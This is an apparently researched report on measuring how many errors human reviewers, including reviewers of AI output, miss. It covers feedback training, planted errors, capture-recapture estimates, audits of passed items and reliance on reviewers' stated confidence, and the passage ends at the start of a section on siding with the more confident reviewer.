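The Radiology Business article *Additional training helps radiologists interpret screening mammograms* summarises a review of 18 training studies. Detection rates improved in every study that measured them on test sets. The article lists detection rates, false alarms and recall rates as the main outcomes, and does not mention radiologists' estimates of their own misses.

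### Letting operators see the automation fail

Skitka's experiments showed that warning people about possible machine failures often does little. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether letting people see the machine fail works better. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

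In the main session, the aid worked for the first nine faults and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail, 80% did not respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail during training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure what the second group had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

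The training did not help with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not check the system more often when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

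Of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 20% had first looked at all the information that contradicted it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) suggests that such people either overlook the contradiction or decide to trust the aid anyway. Training them to check more would not help much. This may partly explain why Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even though some training reduces it.

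Bahner and colleagues recorded which information the students looked at and which faults they dealt with, so their results are about detection. Seeing the aid fail teaches a student something about the aid, but she may still not know what share of its failures she would catch.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers who watch X-ray images of bags almost never see a real bomb or gun. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. When an officer flags one, she immediately learns that it was fictional, and the system records the ones she misses. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the fictional weapons. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum must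 retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Some evidence suggests that the system helps officers find more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. But performance data from these systems are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the effect is.

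Becker and colleagues also tested the idea in the laboratory. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and both targets were rare. The researchers then added displays that always contained a target, usually the same one of the two. With these, students found that letter 79% of the time, up from 70.5%. The rate for the other letter rose only from 67% to 70%, which could be due to chance.

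The extra displays helped even without feedback. Half of the students learned after each extra display whether they had found the target and half did not, and the two groups' gains did not differ reliably. Students who received feedback found more targets overall, but this average includes the part of the experiment in which neither group received feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays work mainly by making a target seem more common, so people look harder for things that resemble it. If so, officers can get better at finding fictional guns without learning anything about how often they miss other threats.

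Neither group of researchers asked people to estimate how many targets they had missed. An officer who knows her threat image projection score could give it as her estimate, but it may overstate how often she catches even the kinds of weapon in the system. Officers at the European airport judged 34% of the fictional images to be unrealistic. If they caught all of those because the images looked odd, they caught only 82% of the rest, compared with 88% overall.

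### When people learn the right answer

Testing whether feedback improves self-knowledge requires measuring confidence as well as errors. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, measured both in 69 trainee family doctors in Rotterdam. Each trainee diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. A randomly chosen half saw the correct diagnosis after each case and compared it with their own.

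The cases were hard, and both groups got only a little over 40% right. Feedback did not reliably reduce overconfidence or bring confidence closer to accuracy.

| Average confidence (1 to 9) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The trainees who received feedback were less confident, but mainly about the diagnoses they got right. The gap between their confidence in right and wrong diagnoses was 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 in the other group. Feedback seems to have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell which diagnoses to doubt. The researchers had not planned to split the cases this way, so this part of the result is tentative.

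An earlier study with easier cases found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the doctors in that study may have settled on a consistently high confidence rating, which is well calibrated when nearly every answer is right. Feedback could likewise lead a reviewer whose AI is right 95% of the time to report high confidence throughout, without teaching her anything about the errors she misses.

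Feedback can also cover the wrong mistakes. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), 347 students compared crime-scene fingerprints with a suspect's. Some students saw the suspect's print alongside three others known not to match, and were told immediately if they wrongly chose one of those three. When they declared a match, these students were overconfident by 28 percentage points, compared with less than one point for students who saw only the suspect's print, even though the method is meant to reduce overconfidence. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students had a similar result.

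Choosing among four prints is harder than judging one, which probably explains much of the difference. But the students made the mistake in about half of their comparisons, and their calibration did not improve over the eight sets they judged. The feedback also covered only false matches. Students who wrongly answered "no match" were not told, so they could not have used the feedback to estimate how many matches they missed.

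### Practice at stating probabilities

Calibration training tries directly to make people's confidence match their accuracy. People state how likely they are to be right, then learn how these probabilities compare with their results. One method uses a graph showing, for example, that a person was right 85% of the time when she said she was 100% sure. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of blackjack players, describes a one-minute session using such a graph and cites earlier studies in which similar feedback reduced overconfidence.

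Simpler methods have done worse. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research in which people's calibration did not improve when they learned the outcome of each judgment or earned scores that reward honest probabilities. It also says that a personal graph may need 100 or more judgments to be useful.

The same paper tests a new method on 300 novices, who judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first made 100 judgments and saw the right answer after each one. They then practised with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. Another saw adjusted probabilities that matched its accuracy and were often close to certain. A third saw only the AI's answers.

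Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the *C* in the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to a typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20. They had mostly learned to give less extreme answers, and did not improve reliably more than the other groups in accuracy or in how well their probabilities separated the two kinds of cell.

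The training helped them because they had been far too certain. It would not help the reviewer who is 98% sure of each item she passes and is right about 97.9% of them. If it lowered her confidence to 95%, she would expect about 48 misses among her 970 passed items when there are actually 20, and she would still not know which items she had misjudged.

Evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over to other tasks. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* found that people who practised judging their own confidence improved their scores for matching confidence to accuracy, while a control group's scores fell. Accuracy on the task itself stayed about the same in both groups because the researchers kept adjusting its difficulty. The researchers concluded that the benefit extended beyond the practised task.

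*A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* describes experiments in which false feedback on one visual task also changed people's confidence on a different task, without affecting their accuracy on either. A reviewer who hears that she is doing well at one kind of checking may therefore become more confident about another kind on which nobody has tested her.

The benefit may also fade. In *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, people were overconfident about new tasks before training and well calibrated just after it, but overconfident again at a later test.

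### Feedback for people who check AI output

Few trials have tested feedback or training on people who check AI output. The closest result comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where payment and immediate feedback led people to reject wrong AI advice more often but did not reliably change their confidence.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study that tried to correct people's self-confidence directly, for instance by asking them to imagine betting on their answers. This helped people decide when to rely on an AI in simple decisions, but was not enough by itself. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites a finding that working with an AI shifted people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence. Most were already overconfident, and their calibration worsened.

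Other research concerns people's beliefs about the AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gave people feedback after every judgment while they tried to learn how an AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. For some of them, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. People who learn such a pattern can better predict when the AI is wrong, which may help them choose what to check, but they don't learn from it how many errors they miss when they check.

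### Single cases and summaries

Feedback on single cases is well suited to teaching detection. If a radiologist clears an image and is immediately shown the faint mark she missed, she can still remember what she looked at and why she dismissed it. An annual report that she missed four cancers doesn't show her the marks or remind her of her reasoning.

Feedback on one case at a time is a poor way to learn a miss rate, because the reviewer has to do the counting herself. If the reviewer in the worked example learned after each of the 1,000 outputs whether she had judged it correctly, she would hear that she was right 980 times. To learn that she misses 40% of errors, she would have to ignore the 950 correct outputs and keep a tally of the other 50. A summary such as "you found 30 of the 50 errors" would give her that tally.

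Surprisingly, Cook and colleagues found that audit reports were barely linked to how accurately radiologists estimated their own performance. The most likely explanation is that ordinary audits summarize the wrong information. They often leave out missed cancers, and they don't compare a radiologist's results with what she had believed, as a calibration graph does.

Test sets can fill part of this gap. Australia's BREAST programme gives radiologists 60 mammograms a year and, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, shows them a summary of how well they detected cancer as soon as they finish. But the test set that Trieu and colleagues took from the programme contained only 20 cancers, so a radiologist who found 16 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Her rate in the clinic may also be lower than on the test, because a third of the women in the test had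 cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening.

### When the truth comes late or never

Geller and colleagues could score their test sets immediately, but wrote that they would have to wait several years to learn whether the radiologists missed fewer cancers in their clinics. Forensic examiners may wait even longer. Rath and colleagues describe the case of Ray Krone, whose teeth two examiners matched to bite marks on a murder victim. An American court sentenced him to death in 1992, and DNA evidence cleared him more than a decade later.

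An organisation that can't wait for outcomes has to use old cases with known answers or invent new ones, and both take a lot of work. In Geller's trial, the researchers asked radiologists for up to 24 hours of work over two years. They invited 403, and only 119 completed the first test. Experts also had to review every mammogram and write the explanations.

When reviewers never find out the correct answer, they can learn only whether an expert agrees with them. Geller's DVD group came closer to the experts' decisions about whom to recall, which is useful if the experts are right. But reviewers can't learn from this feedback about errors that the experts also miss, and a reviewer who comes to agree with the experts may wrongly conclude that she misses almost nothing.

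Feedback on missed AI errors may also go out of date, because companies replace their models often and a new model may make different errors. By the time a reviewer learns what share of one model's errors she missed, she may already be checking another model's output.

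## How can a miss rate be measured without asking the reviewer?

A company can't tell a reviewer that she found 30 of 50 errors unless it can find out that there were 50. In the worked example, it knows that she checked 1,000 outputs, marked 30 as wrong and passed 970, but it doesn't know that 20 of those 970 are wrong.

The company can estimate the reviewer's miss rate by planting errors and counting how many she catches, comparing her catches with another reviewer's, or auditing a sample of the outputs she passed. Each method depends on an assumption that may be false. A complete second review would cost as much as the first, and the second reviewer would miss errors too.

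### Planting known errors

Suppose the company secretly plants 20 errors in the outputs before the review, and the reviewer catches 12 of them, or 60%. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the 30 real errors she found are 60% of the total, so there were 50. In general, the estimated number of real errors is *r* × *S* / *s*, where *r* is the number of real errors found, *S* the number of errors planted and *s* the number of planted errors caught. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972.

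Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78% (the 95% interval), so she may have missed between 8 and 48 real errors. If the company planted 100 errors and she caught 60, the interval would narrow to 50–69%, or between 13 and 30 misses. But 100 planted errors would triple the number of errors in the batch, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. A company that planted one error per 100 outputs would need 10,000 outputs to plant 100, and by then it might have switched to another model.

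The company should count a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, because a reviewer who flags nearly everything will flag most of the items with planted errors, whether or not she understands them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained what was wrong with only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs.

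### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The formula assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If they are more obvious and the reviewer catches 16 of the 20, the estimate falls to 30 × 20 / 16 = 37.5. The company will think she missed seven or eight real errors when she actually missed 20. The results would not reveal the problem, because a reviewer who catches 80% of the planted errors seems to be good at her job.

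Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and others that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud's study supports this by comparing two versions of each of 42 chip designs. One had a real fault, an unintended error in code written by an AI model, and the other had an artificial fault, made by changing a single operator. Twelve AI reviewers missed the real fault in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) but the artificial one in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Using the artificial faults to estimate how many real ones the reviewers missed would have given about nine instead of 28.

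Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, whereas the real faults were part of code that a model had generated to look right. The difference may be smaller for human reviewers, as it was with spreadsheet errors, or for errors planted more skilfully.

Errors that a program plants may leave traces too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a system that inserts contradictions into research papers, and its researchers concede that someone could still game the test. A reader who doesn't know enough to see that an inserted sentence is false might still notice that it doesn't fit the sentences around it.

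*CatchBench* (2026), a paper on faults planted in AI agents' work, recommends testing for such traces. If a simple program that looks only for signs of planting can tell altered work from clean work, the planted faults are not a fair test. A company with human reviewers could similarly ask people who know nothing about the subject to guess which outputs were altered. If they guess better than chance, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

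Some planted errors may not be real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to plant errors in research papers, then checked a sample of 40 by hand to confirm they were genuine. Suppose a company skips this check, and five of its 20 planted errors are not actually wrong. A reviewer who catches nine of the 15 real errors (60%) and correctly passes the other five items will seem to have caught only 45%.

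The mix of planted errors matters as much as their quality. Suppose 20 of the 50 real errors are slips, such as mistyped numbers, and 30 are mistakes in reasoning. The reviewer catches 90% of the slips (18) and 40% of the reasoning mistakes (12), for a total of 30. If the company plants 16 slips and only four reasoning mistakes, she will catch about 16 of the 20, and the formula will again give 37.5 real errors. The company can correct this by applying the formula to each type separately, which gives 20 slips and 30 reasoning mistakes, but it would need to plant many more than four reasoning mistakes for the second figure to be reliable.

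The design in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) allows this kind of breakdown. The researchers plant four types of error in scientific papers at three levels, from subtle to blatant. They make three altered copies of each paper, with only four errors per copy, to stay closer to the number in a typical real paper. They warn that their error types may not match naturally occurring errors.

A company also can't estimate how often its reviewers miss a type of error it doesn't plant. If it plants only false statements, for example, it won't learn how often they overlook omissions. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, every AI system he tested missed the same seven, all of which were omissions he had made by deleting information.

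Reusing real errors, as the researchers did at Bosch, avoids some of these problems. But errors that somebody caught in ordinary work are probably easier to find than those that nobody caught. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly gave radiologists mammograms of 50 women with cancer. Some were harder cases that a radiologist had originally passed as clear, a year or two before screening found the cancer. A company could likewise take errors that reviewers missed but customers later reported, and plant them in later batches.

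### When people know they are being tested

Evans and colleagues slipped the 50 cancer cases and 50 mammograms of healthy women into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. The extra cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%).

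Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in about three hours. They knew this was a test, and half of the women had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed during ordinary work.

Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in ordinary work explains the difference. They argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient depends on them. But the radiologists in the second round also knew they were taking a test, so the study can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being tested. In either case, a hospital that relied on the open test would have underestimated how many cancers its radiologists missed. If they had found 30 real cancers, the hospital would have estimated about four missed cancers from the open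 test, but about 13 from the secret one.

The secret test measured the hospital's radiologists as a group. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 planted cases, far too few to estimate an individual miss rate. Even for the whole group, 15 misses out of 50 could reflect a true miss rate anywhere from 19% to 44%.

An open test could still be useful if the people who miss the most in the test also miss the most at work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 American radiologists' test results with their records in the clinic. Each test contained about 110 mammograms, and the radiologists knew that it included more cancers than usual. Across all the tests, the correlation between their detection rates in the test and in the clinic was only 0.15, which is not reliably above zero.

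The tests worked better when they were more like real screening. The correlation rose to 0.46 for two tests with only 15 cancers each, a third of which experts considered subtle. It was close to zero for tests with 30 cancers. Obvious cancers don't help much in comparing radiologists because nearly everyone finds them. It is less clear why fewer cancers should help.

These correlations are weak partly because of chance. The radiologists' clinical detection rates were based on an average of only 26 cancers each, so even a perfect test would not have matched them closely.

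Miglioretti and colleagues also found that open tests do not always make people look better than they are. Radiologists taking the test found 72–83% of the cancers, and the radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic found 73–83%. The test used scanned copies of film images, viewed on ordinary computers, and the poorer image quality may have cancelled out any advantage of knowing that there were many cancers to find. Miglioretti and colleagues also cite a study in which nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory on the same mammograms. A company therefore can't assume that reviewers' miss rate is higher in real work than on a test and adjust for it.

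Reviewers may also work differently if they learn that the company plants errors, because they will expect more of them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) found an effect of this kind in an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of financial briefs. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. Lijo points out that this result is not direct evidence about people. It does show that a reviewer's belief about the error rate can determine how much it checks.

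Even unannounced planted errors can change how people work. In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, extra displays that always contained a target made students better at finding one of the rare targets. If planted errors make a reviewer search harder, the company will measure her detection rate correctly while the planting continues, but it should not expect the same rate after the planting stops. Evans and colleagues suggest making planted cases a routine part of quality checks, which would avoid this problem.

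### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second group. If many of the second group carry marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the population. Software researchers have adapted this "capture-recapture" method to estimate how many defects two people have missed.

Suppose reviewers A and B each check the same 1,000 outputs without consulting each other. Each finds 30 errors, including 18 that both find. So B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, there are 50 in total (30 / 0.6). This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Together they found 42 different errors (30 + 30 − 18), so by this estimate they both missed eight.

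El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) derive the same result another way in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. Reviewer A alone found 12 errors, reviewer B alone found 12, and both found 18. If the reviewers' catches are independent, A is equally likely to find an error whether or not B found it. Of the 30 errors that B found, A found 18 and missed 12. The same 18-to-12 ratio should hold among the errors that B missed. A found 12 of those, so A must have missed another eight, which neither reviewer found.

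The errors A catches serve as planted errors for B. They are real, so nobody has to invent convincing ones. But since A was able to find them, B may find them more easily than the rest. The estimate is then too low, as the second row of the table shows. In every row, there are 50 errors and each reviewer finds 30.

| Errors that both found | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated misses by both | Actual misses by both |
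|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 42 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 36 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 12 | 48 | 75 | 27 | 2 |

In the second row, the reviewers share blind spots. They catch mostly the same errors, so they seem to have found almost everything, although 14 errors remain. In the third row, the reviewers have different specialities and catch fewer of the same errors, so the estimate is too high.

Reviewers can seem to share blind spots just because some errors are harder to find. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any one of them, while the other 25 are hard and the chance is 30%. Each reviewer will find 30 errors on average, as before. But they will both find about 22.5 of the same ones, most of them easy, so the estimated total will be 40. By that estimate, they both missed two or three errors, when they actually both missed 12 or 13. This happens even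 if the reviewers work separately.

Adding reviewers helps only if at least one of them can see the errors. Litvak planted 100 errors, and the AI systems together found 93 of them, compared with 71 for the best single system. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed how many omissions they had all missed, because those omissions were on none of the lists.

The formula can also be inaccurate when the counts are small, and it gives no answer if the reviewers caught none of the same errors. Chapman's version reduces these problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. In the worked example, it gives (31 × 31 / 19) − 1, or 49.6. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend it for pairs of reviewers, but it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty or for the reviewers' shared blind spots.

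### Tests on documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture with data from professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight developers had separately read each of eight versions of documents describing what a program should do, and each version had between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these readers, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists of defects, and compared the estimates with the known totals.

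With two readers, the median Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 45% too low, which would mean an estimate of 16 for a document with 29 defects. With three readers, an extended version of the formula was still 34% too low. Other formulas also tended to underestimate, or occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that none was accurate enough with fewer than four readers.

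For four or more readers, they recommend the "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of readers who found each defect. If many defects appear on only one reader's list, there are probably more that every reader missed. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* instead favours a group of formulas called sample coverage estimators, reporting that they need the fewest readers to give accurate results.

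If the estimates were always too low by the same proportion, a company could correct them by multiplying by a fixed number. Briand and colleagues tried this, correcting each document's estimate by the typical error on the other documents. The median estimate improved, but with two readers the variance of the Lincoln-Petersen estimates about tripled. Estimates that had been much too low generally remained too low, while those that had been nearly right became too high.

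The true errors may have been even larger, because the known defects were only those that people had made or found while developing the documents, and there could be others that nobody had noticed. In the Norwegian mammography records, too, both radiologists apparently missed more than twice as many visible cancers as this method would imply.

In an earlier study, Eick and colleagues did not know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the capture-recapture estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak support for the method, because it is supposed to replace their impressions. A formula is also not always better than an opinion. El Emam and colleagues found that the median error in developers' own estimates at Bosch was zero, although the developers were reviewing different material and may have guessed the usual number of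 defects.

El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using two reviewers because they judge the estimates by whether they lead to the right decision about a second inspection. In their example, an inspection finds 20 of a document's 30 defects (67%), and the company requires at least 57%. If the estimated total is 20% too low, the company will think there were 24 defects and the inspection found 83% of them, so it will correctly pass the document. But if the company required 75%, the same estimate would lead it to pass a document that it should have inspected again.

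They simulated 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty, with 1,000 inspections of a 30-defect document for each. Chapman's formula gave the best decisions overall and did better than never reinspecting. It is therefore useful to a manager deciding whether to order another inspection, but it can badly misstate the miss rate. In the example above, it implies four missed defects when there are ten.

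### Auditing what the reviewer passed

The company can also look for misses directly by rechecking a random sample of the 970 outputs that the reviewer passed. If it rechecks 150, it should find about three errors, since 20 of the 970 are wrong. Three errors in 150 is 2%, which implies about 19 misses among the 970. The reviewer caught 30 errors, so the estimated detection rate is 61%, close to the true 60%. In general, if the audit finds *x* errors in *n* of the *M* passed items, the estimated number of misses is *M* × *x* / *n*.

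Unlike the other two methods, this one doesn't depend on some errors resembling others. Every passed item has the same chance of being sampled, so the audit is as likely to include a subtle error as an obvious one. But a sample of 150 gives only a rough estimate. If the audit finds three errors, the reviewer may have missed anywhere from about four to 56 in total, and her detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 88%.

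An audit that finds no errors can be even more misleading. If 2% of the passed items were wrong, the chance of drawing 150 correct ones in a row would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. So after a clean audit of 150 items, the company can be 95% confident only that the residual error rate is below about 2%. The "rule of three" puts this upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean items.

A limit of 2% allows for about 19 misses among the 970 passed items. A reviewer with 30 catches and 19 misses has missed 39% of the errors. The rule assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but allowing for the actual size of this batch lowers the limit only to about 17 misses. To be 95% confident that the reviewer had caught at least 90% of the errors, the company would have to rule out her having missed more than three. That would mean auditing about 510 items, more than half of those she passed, and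 finding no errors.

Lijo applies the same reasoning to a company that wants to stop checking an AI system's drafts. In his example, finding an error takes an average of five minutes of checking, and an error that gets through leads to ten hours of work. Stopping is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To establish that with 95% confidence, the company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

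When errors are very rare, auditors usually have to look where errors are most likely. Fewer than two in 1,000 Norwegian women with a clear mammogram developed cancer before their next screening, so a random sample of 150 clear mammograms would usually include none of them. Screening programmes instead re-examine the earlier images of women who were later found to have cancer. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that European guidelines and the Norwegian programme's manual recommend regular reviews. It cites studies in which up to half of the cancers had left a visible sign on the earlier images, although some of these signs were minor and looked harmless.

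Blair and Maron also concentrated on promising material when they showed that the lawyers' searches had found only about 20% of the relevant documents. This approach finds more misses for the same amount of work, but it leaves out any misses elsewhere. An auditor who wants to estimate the total has to sample from all the material and give more weight to the items she was less likely to choose, as platforms can do when they sample videos to measure prevalence.

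### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors miss errors as well. Suppose the auditor in the worked example also catches 60% of the errors in the work she checks. She will find about two of the three in her sample, and the company will estimate that the reviewer missed 12 errors and caught 71%. If the auditor has the same blind spots as the reviewer, she may find none of the three, because the reviewer has already removed the errors that both of them could easily see.

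The company can improve the audit by giving the auditor more time or better sources than the reviewer had, or by choosing an auditor with a different background. It can also mix in some outputs that the reviewer marked as wrong, without telling the auditor which are which. Otherwise, the auditor knows that a colleague has already passed everything she sees, and she may search less carefully because she expects to find little. The company can also count how many of these known errors she catches, although they are likely to be easier to spot than the ones the reviewer missed.

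Auditors can also mistake correct approvals for misses. Mahmud's collection originally included 120 faulty chip designs, each of which had failed a simulated test. He later found that six worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. The AI reviewers had often accepted these six, and those acceptances made up half of the apparent misses. When real misses are rare, a few mistakes in the ground truth can double the measured miss rate. A company should therefore have someone confirm each apparent miss, which takes little time because there are few of them.

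Knowing how a case turned out can make a miss seem more obvious than it was. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the people re-examining the old images know that the woman later had cancer. Hiding the outcome from them, and including images of women who stayed healthy, would give a fairer estimate.

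Finally, the company can plant errors in the audit sample to measure how many the auditor misses. If she catches 12 of 20, it can divide the number of real errors she finds by 0.6 to estimate how many the sample contains. A sample of 150 contains 3.1 real errors on average, of which she will find 1.9, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the 3.1. This correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as those the reviewer has already missed, so the best ones to plant would be errors that earlier reviewers missed.

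## What happens to oversight that relies on reviewers' stated confidence?

An organisation that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers miss still has to decide which work to accept and which to check again, and the obvious guide is the reviewers' own confidence. A manager can accept a batch because the reviewers say they checked it thoroughly, ask for a second opinion only on items the reviewers doubt, or side with the more confident of two reviewers who disagree. Reviewers also use their confidence to decide how long to check. These four uses depend on different kinds of self-knowledge, so confidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

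### Accepting work because reviewers say they checked it

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each says she catches 90% of errors. If they are right and they miss errors independently, both will miss only 1% of the errors (10% of 10%), so their manager can expect at most one undetected error in the batch. But if each reviewer actually catches 60%, both will miss 16% of the errors (40% of 40%), or eight.

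Each reviewer's miss rate is four times what she thinks it is, but the share of errors that gets past both is 16 times what the manager expects. With a third reviewer who makes the same claim, the manager would expect 0.1% of errors to get through, but 6.4% would, which is 64 times as many. Adding reviewers reduces the number of misses but increases the factor by which the manager underestimates them.

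Shared blind spots make the problem worse. The third row of the table uses the earlier mix of easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and hard errors, of which each catches 30%.

| Two reviewers | Errors that both miss, of 50 | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each catches 90%, independently | 0.5 | 1% |
| Each catches 60%, independently | 8 | 16% |
| Each catches 60%, but half of the errors are hard | 12.5 | 25% |
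| Each catches 60%, and they miss the same errors | 20 | 40% |

A manager who relies on two sign-offs needs accurate self-estimates from both reviewers and separate evidence of how much their misses overlap. Both reviewers could correctly say "I catch 60% of errors" without knowing whether they miss the same ones, because neither has seen which errors the other missed.

Agreement between AI systems can mislead in the same way. *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (Yorke, 2026) reports a test in which eight configurations of GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. When all eight chose the same topic, it differed from the human coders' choice 21% of the time. Anyone who took unanimity as proof would have accepted all 191 of these labels. The human coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, and eight configurations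 of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

### Sending doubtful items to a second reader

Confidence is more promising as a way to choose what to recheck. The manager can use it this way without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed, as long as the reviewer tends to be less sure about those errors than about the correct outputs she passed.

Suppose the reviewer who passed 970 outputs, 20 of them wrong, sends the 97 she is least sure about to a second reader, who catches 60% of the errors he receives. If her confidence is unrelated to whether an output is wrong, the 97 contain about two of the errors, as a random tenth would. The second reader catches about one, and about 19 remain. If the 97 contain eight of the errors, he catches about five, and about 15 remain.

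Earlier studies roughly indicate which result is more realistic. The area under the curve, where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, was 0.62 for people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT and 0.77 for the experts who checked EduPanel's scores. If confidence follows bell-shaped curves of equal width for misses and correct outputs, these areas give the middle rows of the table.

| How informative her confidence is | Misses among the 97 | Misses the second reader catches | Misses left |
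|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (area 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Like the ChatGPT users' (0.62) | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Like the EduPanel experts' (0.77) | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Perfectly (1) | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The middle rows are probably optimistic. The experts' figure of 0.77 includes errors they had caught, and in the laboratory research, confidence was less informative after people said that nothing was there. The second reader may also share the reviewer's blind spots and catch fewer than 60% of the errors she missed.

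Even if stated confidence were a perfect guide to the misses, eight errors would remain, the same number as if the second reader had reread all 970 items. Informative doubts therefore mainly save work. The second reader reads about 20 items for each error he catches when the 97 items contain eight misses, and about 80 when they contain only two.

For this use, it doesn't matter if the reviewer is too confident overall, as long as the manager asks for the tenth of her decisions that she is least sure about. A fixed cutoff, such as "recheck anything below 90%", is riskier because a reviewer who says "98%" about everything would never send anything on.

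Yorke found a similar problem with confidence scores from AI systems. The same cutoff would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels to a human reviewer, depending on how she configured the model, although accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Those scores came from a model, but people also use confidence scales very differently from one another. Sending on the tenth of items each reviewer was least certain about avoids this problem, but it selects the same share of a careful reviewer's work as of a careless one's.

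### Siding with the more confident reviewer

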